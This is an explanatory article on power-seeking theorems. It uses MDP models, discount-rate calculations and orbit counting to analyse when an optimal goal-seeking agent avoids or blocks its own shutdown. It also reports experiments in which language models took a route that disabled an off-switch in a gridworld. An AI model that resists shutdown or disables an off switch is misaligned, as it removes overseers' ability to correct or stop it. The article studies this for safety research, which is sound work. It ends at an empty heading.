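# Power-seeking theorems for agents rewarded only for reaching a goal state

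## The coffee argument and the model used to test it

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about agents that always take the best available action for some goal. They concern how often, across many possible goals, the best course of action avoids shutdown or keeps options open. Researchers developed them to check an older, informal argument about artificial intelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, summed up that argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, repeats the remark.

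Russell gave the longer version in a 2016 article for Scientific American, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* Suppose someone sends out a robot whose sole directive is to fetch coffee. The robot can't bring the coffee if it stops working first, so it has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, or even to kill anyone who might get in the way. Russell stresses that this interest in continuing to exist follows from having a purpose; it is "not innate", and no human puts it there. On slides for a later talk, which TU Wien has published, he sets out the reasoning almost as a syllogism: the robot must fetch the coffee, it can't do that if it's dead, therefore it must disable the switch.

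So it seems hard to deny that a task can give a robot a reason to survive without mentioning survival. But the two premises alone don't show that the robot would disable its off switch. There must also be some chance that someone will press the switch before the coffee arrives, the robot must be able to prevent this, and preventing it must help the task more than it hinders it. The theorems mostly generalize a weaker conclusion that needs none of these conditions, which is that shutting down before delivery is worse for the task than carrying on.

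In *Human Compatible*, Russell generalizes the coffee argument, claiming that machines will act to preserve themselves given "more or less *any* definite objective". Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, quotes the passage and points out that the qualifier "more or less" is important, since one could also give a machine the objective of being off.

The idea predates the coffee example. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, used the example of a chess-playing robot, which can't play chess once it is turned off. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the point into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His first example of such an aim is survival, provided the final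 goal extends some way into the future.

Sceptics reply that this argument projects human drives onto machines. The psychologist Steven Pinker complains of "a parochial alpha-male psychology" in stories of AI takeover, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has said that AIs will have no self-preservation instinct unless people build one in. Russell quotes both in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* and answers that it makes no difference whether people build the instinct in, because the same behaviour arises as a subgoal of whatever objective they give the machine.

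Russell is right on this narrow point, since the coffee argument has no premise about an instinct. Bostrom also begins his paper with a warning against anthropomorphism, and he dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. He notes that people file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other aims, and that nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

LeCun had better replies than the one about instincts. In 2019 he, Russell, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and others debated the question publicly in a thread preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human has some probability, "however small", of switching it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. He said the optimal solution includes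 pressing the button. LeCun answered that the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee, and that only a very foolish designer would leave safeguards out of the objective. Zador questioned whether attacking humans is optimal, since they may retaliate. Russell replied that it is optimal in the problem as he had defined it.

LeCun and Zador were proposing a different objective (one that ends, or one with safeguards) and a different environment (one where the agent faces retaliation). Neither had found a mistake in the inference. To make progress, one has to specify both the objective and the environment.

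### The robot as a Markov decision process

Problems like the coffee robot's are usually written as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of decision-making with states, actions and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The robot's states might be "in the hall", "in the kitchen with an empty cup", "in the kitchen with a full cup", "at the desk with the coffee" and "off". Its actions include driving and pouring. If pouring fills the cup 95% of the time, that probability is the same however the robot got to the kitchen and however often it has spilled before.

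A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. For example, a policy might be to pour when the cup is empty and drive to the desk when it is full. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more expected reward.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), the paper with the central theorems, starts from a "rewardless MDP", which has states, actions and transitions but no reward function. It then examines what happens when different reward functions are added. The simplest kind is the goal-state indicator reward, written e_g, which equals 1 in each time step that the agent spends in the goal state g and 0 in every other state. For the coffee robot, g is being at the desk with the coffee.

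Under e_g, the robot receives the same reward for every step it spends at the desk, so it always has a reason to keep running. LeCun's first reply was about a task that finishes, and he would have a point if the reward came only once, on delivery, because the robot would then lose nothing by being shut down afterwards. Rewarding every step is a modelling choice, and the coffee story alone does not justify it.

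Next, time. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which reward is multiplied for each step of delay. A robot that reaches the desk after three steps and stays there collects

γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵ + … = γ³/(1 − γ),

which is 7.29 when γ = 0.9. If it takes a detour and arrives after five steps, it gets 5.90, about a fifth less. With γ = 0.5 the same detour wipes out three quarters of the value (0.25 falls to 0.0625). An agent with γ near 1 is farsighted, in the sense that delay costs it little.

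The answer to Russell's toy problem depends on the discount rate γ. Suppose that pressing the button takes one time step, and that the human can switch the robot off only while it is on its way to the desk, which happens with probability p. Ignoring the button is worth (1 − p)γ³/(1 − γ), and pressing it first is worth γ⁴/(1 − γ). Pressing is better exactly when γ is greater than 1 − p, so against a 1% risk the robot needs a discount rate above 0.99. Russell's "however small" therefore holds if pressing the button takes no time, or if the robot is patient enough. Otherwise the robot may accept a small risk of shutdown to reach its goal sooner.

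In the limiting case γ = 1, the sum above has no finite value, so one uses average reward per step over an unlimited future instead. Events that happen only finitely often do not affect this average. A robot that reaches the desk and stays there has an average of 1, whether it arrives after three steps or three thousand. A robot that visits the desk once and leaves for good has an average of 0. Under this criterion, pressing the button does not lower the robot's average reward, and "however small" is literally true.

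An absorbing state is one the agent cannot leave, whatever action it takes; Turner and colleagues call it a terminal state. The shutdown state, ∅, is the absorbing state that represents the agent being off or destroyed. Once the coffee robot is in ∅ it stays there, because nobody in the model switches it back on. A 1-cycle is a state in which the agent can choose to stay forever, whether or not it could also leave. The desk is a 1-cycle because the robot can wait there indefinitely, though it can also drive back to the kitchen. Every absorbing state is also a 1-cycle.

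In this MDP, a person who controls the off switch appears only as a set of transition probabilities, as a power cut would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined what difference this makes. In their off-switch game, a robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot knows only that the plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the human. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting for a human who vetoes only the bad plan is worth 5, so the robot does better to let the human decide. If the human instead vetoes or approves at random with equal probability, waiting is worth 1, and the robot does better to act without waiting.

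A robot that knows its fixed reward function is closer to the coin-toss case, because being switched off gives it no information about what its reward should have been. The coffee argument and the theorems built on it concern agents of this kind. They don't cover the robot in the off-switch game, which is uncertain about what its reward should be.

### An environment with eight states

Turner and colleagues illustrate their results with a small environment in which each action has only one possible outcome. Nearly every distinction in the theory appears in this example.

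The agent starts at state ★ and has three moves. Going up leads to the shutdown state ∅. Going left leads to ℓ◁, the entry to a region of three states, and going right leads to r▷, the entry to another region of three. The agent can't return to ★, cross between the regions, or reach ∅ from either region, so it chooses whether to shut down only once, at the first step.

The other two states on the left are ℓ↙ and ℓ↖. The agent can stay at ℓ↙ forever or move from there to ℓ↖, but from ℓ↖ it must return to ℓ↙ on the next step.

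The states r↘ and r↗ are on the right. From r▷ the agent can go directly to either, stay there for any length of time, and move between them. The two sides differ because r↗ has a loop that lets the agent remain there, while its counterpart ℓ↖ has none. The agent can therefore match on the right anything it can do on the left, but not the reverse.

The environment therefore has four 1-cycles, namely ∅, ℓ↙, r↘ and r↗, and only ∅ among them is absorbing. For the coffee robot one might picture ★ as the hall, r↘ as the desk, r↗ as the kitchen counter, ℓ↙ as a charging dock and ℓ↖ as a doorway that the robot may pass through but must not block. (The picture is only an aid. The states in the paper have no such meanings.)

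If the goal is the desk, r↘, and γ = ½, the agent does best by going right through r▷ to the desk and staying there. Reward starts after two steps, so the discounted total is ¼ + ⅛ + … = ½. Under average reward, the agent can earn 1 with this goal, or with any other goal state where it can stay forever. If the goal is ℓ↖, it can earn at most ½, because it can be there only every other step. If the goal is ★ or one of the entry states, its average reward is always 0, because it passes through that state at most once.

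Writing down the environment and the reward separately makes it easier to see that the participants in the 2019 debate were often answering different questions.

Russell was talking about what one given goal implies. If the goal is to reach the desk and the environment is fixed, we can calculate whether shutdown is a mistake. He called his toy problem "a simple mathematical observation", and that description is accurate for this question.

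It is harder to say what most goals imply. Avoiding shutdown cannot be optimal for every goal, because an agent rewarded only for reaching the shutdown state ∅ does best by shutting down. Proving a claim about "most" goals therefore requires a definition of "most". Turner and colleagues define it by comparing reward functions that differ only in which states get which rewards.

No calculation about optimal policies can settle what a trained system will do. Training may fall well short of an optimal policy, and it may produce a system that does not pursue the reward at all. Turner came to think the gap between optimal policies and trained systems was very wide. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the post in which he had presented the theory to other AI safety researchers. He called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically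 irrelevant to alignment", the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He objected to the post's account of what reward does in training, but not to its mathematics. Evidence about what trained systems will do has to come from elsewhere, such as experiments that put language models in a position to resist shutdown.

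## Why one goal is enough to make shutdown a mistake

Suppose an agent has the goal-state indicator reward e_g, where g is any state other than the shutdown state ∅, and a discount rate γ strictly between 0 and 1. The value V(s) of a state s is the largest expected discounted reward that any policy can earn starting from s. The proof that shutting down is a mistake has four steps.

1. ∅ is absorbing, so an agent that enters it never visits g again and collects nothing. Hence V(∅) = 0.
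2. Suppose that from some state s the agent has a chance of reaching g. Take a shortest route, n steps long. Such a route never passes through the same state twice, so a single policy can prescribe the right action at every point along it. If this policy completes the route with probability q, it earns at least qγⁿ. No state has a negative reward, so whatever happens in the other cases can't subtract from this. Hence V(s) ≥ qγⁿ > 0.
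3. Now compare two actions in the same state. One surely leads to ∅. The other leads, with some probability w > 0, to a state s′ from which the agent can reach g (s′ may be g itself). Both bring the same reward for the current step, because reward depends only on where the agent is. From the next step on, the first action is worth γ × 0 = 0 and the second is worth at least γ × w × V(s′), which is positive.
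4. An optimal policy always picks an action of the highest value, so it never picks the one that leads to ∅.

Shutdown can be a mistake by a very small margin. Suppose a robot with γ = 0.9 has a 5% chance of reaching its goal in 20 steps, and could then spend only one step there. Its expected reward is about 0.006, while shutdown gives it 0.

The four steps apply separately to each goal that the agent still has a chance of reaching, so they don't require comparing goals, symmetry in the environment, or a view about which goals are common. The theorems of Turner and colleagues do need symmetries, because they count over whole orbits, the sets of reward functions that differ only in which states get which rewards. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, also treats each goal separately in a similar argument about human override. The philosopher Gallow had objected that conclusions about agents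 with randomly selected desires depend on how one specifies the random selection. Clark replies that his claim doesn't involve a random selection, since an early shutdown interferes with any goal that takes time to achieve, whatever other goals there might be.

This seems right, but most of the content is in the conditions Clark attaches to his claim, and he himself calls it "nearly analytic" once they are in place. One condition is that the goal requires the agent's continued operation, which excludes a task that the agent could delegate or set irreversibly in motion. The proof above builds this condition in by assigning no reward after shutdown, whatever the state of the world.

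In the eight-state environment, the agent can reach all six states in the left and right regions from the start, ★. If any one of them is the goal, the proof applies and going up to ∅ is a mistake at every γ between 0 and 1. If the goal is ★, the agent has already received its one step of reward and can't return, so all three moves tie. If the goal is ∅, the proof doesn't apply and going up is optimal.

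Step 1 applies to any state from which the agent can no longer reach g, not just shutdown. In their work on automated planning, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012, *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*) call such a state a "dead end", and their examples of disaster include an airplane flying into a storm. For a robot whose goal is r↘, on the right, turning left is exactly as bad as shutting down, even though the robot would keep running forever in the left region.

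The proof depends on the shutdown action leading to ∅ with certainty. An action that only risks shutdown can be optimal, for instance if the only corridor to the desk runs past the switch. The proof also depends on ∅ having value zero and no reward being negative. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) includes a proof that an idealized agent whose rewards are all negative, while death still counts as 0, seeks certain immediate death.

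### What happens once the coffee has arrived

The robot's reward for "fetch the coffee" can be defined in at least three ways. These definitions have the same implications for shutdown before delivery but different implications for shutdown afterwards.

The first is e_g, which gives a reward of 1 for every step at the desk. With γ = 0.99, a robot that has just arrived has an expected total discounted reward of 100 if it stays and 1 if it shuts down on the next step. The loss from shutdown is greatest on arrival, because the reward is no longer discounted for travel time.

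Alternatively, the designer could give the robot a reward of 1 when it arrives and end the episode there. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments from DeepMind, uses nearly this scheme, giving an agent 50 points and ending the episode when it enters the goal cell. In an MDP, ending the episode amounts to moving the agent into an absorbing state that gives no reward, which has the same value as ∅. LeCun's reply therefore holds for this task, and the robot is indifferent to shutdown after delivery.

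The third option is to drop rewards for speed and have the robot maximize the probability that it ever arrives, a problem Kolobov and colleagues call MAXPROB. Once the robot is at the desk, the probability is 1, and no later event can change it. Without discounting, maximizing this probability is equivalent to maximizing a reward on arrival. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) solves MAXPROB this way, with a payoff of 1 for entering the terminal state and 0 for every other move.

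| What the robot maximizes | Value of surely arriving after n steps | Loss from shutdown right after arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 for every step at the goal | γⁿ/(1 − γ) | γ/(1 − γ) |
| Reward of 1 on arrival, then the episode ends | γⁿ | 0 |
| Probability of ever arriving | 1 | 0 |

In all three cases, a robot that shuts down before it arrives gets 0, and a robot that still has a chance of arriving has a positive value. So the proof applies almost unchanged before delivery, and LeCun's reply helps only with the period after delivery.

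I think writing tasks that end is partly the right answer, but the robot's indifference to shutdown is more fragile than the table suggests. An indifferent robot won't accept any loss to prevent its own shutdown or to allow it, so if it happens to be standing in front of the switch, it has no reason to move. The indifference also disappears if another order comes in and the robot is rewarded for the second cup as well.

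The robot also has to be certain that it has finished. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, illustrates this with the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*, whose task is only to fill one cauldron. If the broom maximizes expected score and assigns a probability of 99.9% to the cauldron being full, it will use any spare resources to push the probability higher. This problem can't arise in an MDP, where the agent always observes its state. But a real coffee robot that is 99.9% sure it has served the right person could still gain up to 0.001 in expected reward by staying on to check. If checking has no downside, that is enough to break the tie between shutting down and staying on.

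Average reward creates a different kind of tie. Suppose the agent at ★ has r▷ as its goal, which it can pass through only once. At any γ below 1, going right is worth γ and shutting down is worth 0, so shutdown is a mistake. But the average reward is 0 either way, so shutting down at once is also optimal. The proof for average reward therefore needs a stronger premise, that the agent has some chance of spending a positive long-run share of its time in g.

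Whether these ties are a real exception depends on what γ = 1 means. Besides average reward, Turner and colleagues define a set of policies that remain optimal as γ approaches 1. Going right to r▷ is strictly better than shutting down at every γ along the way, so going right belongs to this set and shutting down does not. The tie therefore comes from averaging the reward, not from patience as such.

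### How much delay the robot would accept

So far the robot has chosen between shutting down and carrying on. The worry about off switches is that it will act to stop someone else from shutting it down, which takes extra effort.

Suppose the robot is n steps from the desk and gets a reward of 1 on arrival. If it drives straight there, someone will press the switch before it arrives with probability p. It can rule this out by blocking the switch first, but then it arrives k steps later. Driving straight is worth (1 − p)γⁿ and blocking the switch is worth γⁿ⁺ᵏ. Dividing both by γⁿ, we find that prevention pays only if

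γᵏ > 1 − p.

The distance to the desk cancels out. With γ = 0.99 and a delay of two steps, γᵏ is 0.9801, so the robot blocks the switch only if p is above roughly 2%. A delay of 10 steps raises the threshold to 9.6%, and a delay of 100 steps raises it to 63%. Without discounting, the left side is 1 however long the delay, so the robot blocks the switch for any p above 0.

Russell's toy problem was the case k = 1. There the robot got a reward for every step at the desk, but the condition was the same because the extra factor 1/(1 − γ) appears on both sides and cancels. The factor cancels only if the risk of shutdown ends on arrival. Suppose nobody will touch the switch before delivery, but afterwards there is a 1% chance at each step that someone will press it. A robot with a single reward on arrival wouldn't accept even one step of delay to prevent this. A robot with γ = 0.99 and a reward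 for every step at the desk expects about 50 from its time there if it leaves the switch alone and 100 if it has blocked it, so it would accept a delay of up to 68 steps. The choice between the first two rows of the table can therefore matter much more than the exact value of p.

A more patient robot, meaning one with a higher γ, also accepts a longer delay. If p is 10%, a robot with γ = 0.99 accepts a delay of up to 10 steps, and one with γ = 0.999 accepts up to 105. Clark cites a more general theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in which the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to influence a shutdown button.

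Blocking a switch may not work perfectly in practice. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a setup of Thornley's in which an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to press it, and each choice only changes the probability that the button is pressed. If the coffee robot can lower the risk from p to f but not to 0, the condition becomes γᵏ(1 − f) > 1 − p. When prevention takes no time, any reduction in the risk is enough. This fits a theorem in the same paper that, under Thornley's conditions, an agent that prefers the unpressed outcome reliably chooses prevention.

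The formula also covers Zador's objection that humans may retaliate. If interfering with the switch makes people more likely to turn the robot off, then f is larger than p and prevention doesn't benefit the robot at any discount rate. Zador was in effect proposing a different value of f from Russell's, and the mathematics doesn't determine which is more realistic.

When a plan has costs other than delay, the agent needs a rule for weighing them against the risk of failure. Kolobov and colleagues imagine someone with a ticket for a concert in another city that evening. A private jet would almost guarantee arrival, while an ordinary flight is much cheaper but has a layover, and the traveler might well miss the connection. Missing the concert would waste only the price of the ticket, so the ordinary flight is the sensible choice. For climbers on Mount Everest, who would not risk their lives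 to save any amount of money, they propose choosing the plan most likely to succeed and considering cost only among plans that tie. A robot that reasons like the concert-goer leaves the switch alone when the risk is small, whereas one that follows the Everest rule removes all the risk it can, whatever the cost.

Leike and colleagues turned this kind of choice into a test. In their off-switch environment, the way to the goal leads through a cell that has a 50% chance of holding the agent there until the episode ends. A button elsewhere in the grid disables the cell. The agent loses 1 point per step, including steps it spends stuck, and there is no discounting. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) gives the length of the direct route as 8 steps and the route by way of the button as 12. With 50 points for arriving and a limit of 100 steps per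 episode, an agent that ignores the button gets 42 points half the time and −100 the other half, or −29 on average. An agent that takes the detour always gets 38, so the detour is better. If we remove the step penalty and discount the reward on arrival instead, the detour is better only when the discount factor γ is above 0.84.

The single-goal argument establishes the direction of an incentive, but the incentive's size depends on how heavily the agent discounts the future and on what it gives up by resisting. The agent must also be able to resist. In the eight-state environment, no one else can shut the agent down, so the proof shows only that the agent shouldn't enter ∅ voluntarily. If a human will press a shutdown switch with the same probability whatever the agent does, the agent's prospects are worse than they would be without the switch, but no action will reduce the risk. Clark makes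 this distinction for human override in general, speaking of an incentive when the agent can reduce the risk without giving up too much, and of a "regret" when it can't.

An agent must also recognize its situation, and calculations about optimal policies assume that it does. Gallego gave language models a description of how the off-switch grid works, without mentioning safety. He reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when not warned about danger, took the 12-step route that crosses the button, as expected from the incentive. Gemini 3 Flash rarely stepped on the button, but it also scored far fewer points.

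Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used the same environment but told the models only what the grid looked like, who they were in it and which moves they could make. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect safety score. Çağatan and Zhao read through its attempts and found that it had mistaken the interruption cell for an item to collect. It walked straight into the cell, got stuck, and concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

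## Counting over all possible goals

The single-goal argument fails for more complicated reward functions. A designer might penalize the robot for every spill, value two desks differently, or attach a small reward to being off, and then shutdown is not guaranteed to be worth the least. To cover these cases as well, one has to consider every reward function the environment allows and ask what holds for most of them.

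Turner and colleagues, who published their theorems at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, needed a definition of "most" that works for infinitely many reward functions. A share of an infinite collection depends on how one measures the collection, so they sorted reward functions into finite families and defined "most" as a majority within each family.

### Orbits and votes

The coffee robot's reward function assigns 1 to the desk and 0 to everywhere else. If we swap the desk with the kitchen counter, we get a new reward function that assigns 1 to the counter and 0 to everywhere else. A permutation of states can also rearrange rewards among more than two states, but it never changes the amounts. The environment stays fixed, so the corridors and the off switch don't move. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that permutations can produce from it.

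Eight states have 8! = 40,320 permutations. If the eight rewards all differ, every permutation gives a different reward function, so the orbit has 40,320 members. A goal-state indicator has a single 1, so permuting it changes only which state has the 1. Each of the eight states has it under 5,040 permutations. The orbit of e_g is therefore the set of all eight goal-state indicators, and for agents with such rewards, "most reward functions" means "most choices of goal state".

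To compare going right with going left at ★, we count two groups of reward functions in each orbit: those for which right is optimal and left isn't, and those for which left is optimal and right isn't. Turner and colleagues say that right is optimal for most reward functions if the first group is at least as large as the second in every orbit.

This standard is demanding because every reward function belongs to some orbit, and right must not lose in any orbit. The result therefore still holds for a narrower family of reward functions, provided the family includes every permutation of its members. But a tie in every orbit would also meet the standard. To show that right is ahead, one must also show that the reverse claim fails, meaning that right wins in at least one orbit. The second half of each theorem gives conditions for this.

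The formal definition covers probability distributions over reward functions, since we may not know which reward function a future system will have. Each distribution counts toward whichever action is more likely to be optimal under it. A known reward function is the special case where that function has probability 1. All members of an orbit count equally, although Turner and colleagues note that people may be more likely to specify some members than others.

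Take a reward function that gives 1 in every state except one bad state, where it gives 0. Its orbit has eight members, one for each choice of the bad state. If the bad state is ∅, shutting down at ★ is a mistake. If it is any other state, shutting down at once is optimal, but so is some plan that keeps the agent running and away from the bad state. Avoiding shutdown is therefore strictly better for one member and tied with shutting down for the other seven. Because ties are not counted, most of these reward functions favour avoiding shutdown in the technical sense, even though an agent could shut down immediately and lose nothing under seven of the eight.

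### The vote among the eight goals

Goal-state indicators produce fewer ties. The table gives the result at ★ for each possible goal, worked out directly from the environment's layout.

| Goal state | Shutdown, γ between 0 and 1 | Shutdown, average reward | Left or right, γ between 0 and 1 | Left or right, average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ★ | tie | tie | tie | tie |
| ∅ | strictly better | strictly better | tie | tie |
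| ℓ◁ | strictly worse | tie | left | tie |
| ℓ↙ | strictly worse | strictly worse | left | left |
| ℓ↖ | strictly worse | strictly worse | left | left |
| r▷ | strictly worse | tie | right | tie |
| r↘ | strictly worse | strictly worse | right | right |
| r↗ | strictly worse | strictly worse | right | right |

With discounting, shutdown is strictly worse than the best alternative for six goals, strictly better for one and equally good for one. Under average reward, it is strictly worse for four, strictly better for one and equally good for three. The two goals that change from strictly worse to equally good are the entry states ℓ◁ and r▷, which add nothing to a long-run average.

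For indicator rewards, we can apply the single-goal argument to each goal state and count the results. Suppose a robot can shut down with certainty, and that if it keeps running it has a chance of reaching k other states later. With discounting, running is then better for k goals, and shutting down is better for only one, the goal of being shut down.

The same count applies to agents that prefer to be off. Imagine a robot that loses 1 point per step in every state except ∅. It does best to shut down at once. Its reward function is e_∅ with 1 subtracted everywhere, and subtracting the same amount from every state doesn't change how plans compare, so counting over its orbit gives the same result as counting over the eight indicators. In the other seven members of the orbit, the state without a penalty is somewhere else, and for six of those the robot should keep running to get there. Although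 the first robot's preference is still real, the count shows that few ways of rearranging these rewards have the same effect. The count also treats ∅ as a state whose reward can be swapped with any other, which is a substantive assumption about what being off is like.

### The swap behind the theorems

Left is better for as many of the eight goals as right is, three each with discounting and two each under average reward. Yet Turner and colleagues prove that right has the advantage, and their proof shows where it comes from.

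Let φ be the permutation that swaps each state on the left with its counterpart on the right. It exchanges ℓ◁ with r▷, ℓ↙ with r↘, and ℓ↖ with r↗, and leaves ★ and ∅ unchanged. Every route through the left region has a mirror image on the right that takes the same number of steps. The right region also has routes with no counterpart on the left, those where the agent ends by staying at r↗.

Let R be any reward function under which the agent can earn more by going left than by going right, and let φR be R after the swap. Let left(R) and right(R) be the most the agent can earn under R by going left and by going right, respectively.

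Whatever the agent could earn on the left under R, it can earn on the right under φR, because the rewards have moved along with the route. So right(φR) is at least left(R). Conversely, every route on the left now pays what its mirror image on the right used to pay. Those mirror images are only some of the routes on the right, so left(φR) is at most right(R). Since R voted for left, right(R) is less than left(R). Putting these together gives

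left(φR) ≤ right(R) < left(R) ≤ right(φR).

Under φR, then, going right is strictly better than going left. It is also at least as good as shutting down, because the swap didn't change the reward in ★ or ∅ and left(R) was already at least as high as the value of shutdown. Going right is therefore optimal under φR.

No vote for right is used twice. Performing the swap a second time restores the original reward function, so two different reward functions can't become the same one. Each vote for left is therefore paired with its own vote for right in the same orbit, so left can't get more votes than right in any orbit.

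Some reward functions for which right is better may have no partner in the pairing, as in the orbit with one bad state. If the bad state is ℓ↙, the agent can't avoid it after going left, because it must keep returning there from ℓ↖, so right is better. After the swap, the bad state is r↘. The agent can avoid that by going straight to r↗ and staying there, so left and right are equally good. With discounting, right is better for two reward functions in this orbit and left is better for one. Under average reward, the counts are one and zero.

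Indicator rewards don't capture this difference between the regions. Each goal in the two regions lies on only one side, so one action gives the agent some reward and the other gives it none. The loop at r↗ lets the agent spend all its time there, while it can spend at most half its time at ℓ↖. This doesn't affect the vote, which depends only on which action is better and not on by how much. In this environment, the indicator vote simply counts the goals the agent can reach on each side. With discounting, each side has three. Under average reward, each side has two states to which the agent can keep returning.

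### How large the advantage of going right can be

For some distributions, the count over the orbit reduces to a single comparison of probabilities. If the reward of each state is drawn independently from the same distribution, shuffling the states leaves the overall distribution unchanged. Its orbit therefore has only one member, and under that distribution going right is at least as likely to be optimal as going left.

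Suppose, for instance, that each reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, and that the agent maximizes average reward. Shutting down yields the reward of ∅. Going right yields the higher of the rewards in r↘ and r↗. Going left yields either the reward of ℓ↙ or the average of ℓ↙ and ℓ↖, whichever is higher. Working out the integral gives these probabilities of being optimal:

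- right: 47.1%
- left: 29.4%
- shutdown: 23.5%

Going right gets exactly twice the share of shutdown, because the agent can stay in two states after going right but only one after shutting down. If the agent could also stay at ℓ↖, left and right would each get 40%. If ℓ↖ didn't exist, left would get 25%, the same as each of r↘, r↗ and ∅. A state that the agent can occupy only every other step therefore adds to an action's share, but much less than a state where it can stay.

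Going right is optimal in 47.1% of cases here, although Turner and colleagues write that it is optimal for most reward functions. They are comparing right with left, and a third option can keep either of them below one half. For a similar reason, two "most" claims don't always combine into one. When comparing how much power different states give the agent, Turner and colleagues point out that the members of an orbit that satisfy one inequality need not be the ones that satisfy another.

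### Keeping options open at any discount rate

The argument about left and right is an instance of a general result, Proposition 6.9. The proposition uses what the paper calls a visit distribution, the expected discounted number of steps a policy spends in each state. This distribution depends on when the agent reaches each state as well as where it ends up. For example, if the agent goes from ★ through r▷ to r↘ and stays there, the visit distribution assigns 1 to ★, γ to r▷ and γ²/(1 − γ) to r↘.

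Take two actions, a and a′, at a state s. The part of the proposition that concerns optimal behaviour has two conditions:

1. Some swap of states turns every visit distribution available after a′ into one available after a.
2. The agent can get from s to the states beyond these two actions only by taking one of the two (or an action with identical effects) at s.

Under these conditions, a is optimal for most reward functions as compared with a′, at every γ from 0 to 1, where γ = 1 means the limit as γ approaches 1, not average reward. If the options after a also include a visit distribution that lies outside the copy and is strictly best for some reward function, the reverse claim fails at every γ strictly between 0 and 1. Going directly to r↗ and staying there produces such a distribution.

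The second condition serves the same purpose as leaving ∅ alone in the proof above. If another action at s could also lead into the two regions, moving the rewards there would change that action's value, which might then exceed the values of both a and a′.

Turner and colleagues apply the idea to a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. A robot that leaves the vase intact can still break it later, but a robot that has broken it can't restore it. They say the proposition "suggests" that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately. The caution seems right, because whether an exact copy exists depends on the details of the room. It also matters that "at the door with the vase intact" and "at the door with the vase broken" are separate states here. If the vase is out of the robot's way, a reward function that assigns both states the same reward gives the robot no reason either to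 protect the vase or to break it.

The proposition requires an exact copy, which is a strict condition. Suppose we lengthen the corridor on the right so that the robot needs one more step to get from r▷ to r↘ or r↗. The right region still contains everything it did before, but the robot reaches either state later than it would reach the matching state on the left. The visit distributions no longer match, so the proposition no longer applies to the choice.

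It does not apply to shutdown at ★ either. An agent that goes up reaches its final state after one step, but an agent that goes right must first pass through r▷, so no path on the right has the same timing as shutdown. With discounting, shutdown gets more votes than going right in some orbits.

### Where agents end up under average reward

Under average reward the timing problem disappears, because the time it takes to arrive doesn't affect the long-run average. For a given reward function, a policy's average reward depends only on its recurrent state distribution (RSD), the long-run share of time it spends in each state. Six RSDs are possible from ★. The agent can end up spending all its time at ∅, ℓ↙, r↘ or r↗, or it can divide its time equally between the two inner states on the left or the two on the right. None of these RSDs includes ★, ℓ◁ or r▷, and none would include the extra stretch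 of corridor.

Alternating between r↘ and r↗ is never strictly best, since the agent does at least as well by staying at whichever has the higher reward. But it can be strictly best to alternate between ℓ↙ and ℓ↖, because that is the only way for the agent to spend half its time at ℓ↖.

Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of RSDs, a larger set D and a smaller set D′. It assumes that a swap of states turns every member of D′ into a member of D, and that the states in D and D′ don't appear in any other RSD that is strictly best for some reward function. Then, for most reward functions, an agent that maximizes average reward does at least as well by ending up in D as in D′. The reverse claim fails if D also contains an RSD that is strictly best for some reward function and that the swap doesn't produce from a member of D′.

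To compare going left with going right, we let D be the set of three RSDs on the right and D′ the set of two on the left. The only remaining RSD is staying at ∅. We can now also compare going right with shutting down, by letting D′ contain only the RSD of staying at ∅ and swapping ∅ with r↘. The copy is exact, because the extra step the agent takes to reach r↘ doesn't matter for the theorem. The swap doesn't affect the two alternating states on the left, so both assumptions hold.

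The theorem applies only to average reward. Turner and colleagues leave its connection to optimality at γ close to 1 for future work. For goal-state indicators, this gap doesn't change the result for shutdown at ★, since the table shows shutdown also losing at every γ below 1.

Corollary 6.14 is the special case in which D′ contains a single 1-cycle, such as ∅ or the desk. If the agent can be sure of reaching and staying in either of two different 1-cycles, then for most reward functions, ending up outside the first is at least as good as ending up in it. With a third such 1-cycle, the reverse claim fails. The proof swaps the first 1-cycle with the second. The theorem's second assumption then holds trivially, because D and D′ together include every RSD, so there are no others for the swap to change.

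In one respect the corollary requires more than the single-goal argument, which needed only some chance of reaching the goal. The agent must be able to reach the alternative 1-cycle with probability 1. Suppose every route to the desk carries a 1% risk that the robot falls down a stairwell and nobody retrieves it. The desk then doesn't qualify, although shutting down is still a mistake for a robot whose goal is the desk.

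### Why the result bites for shutdown

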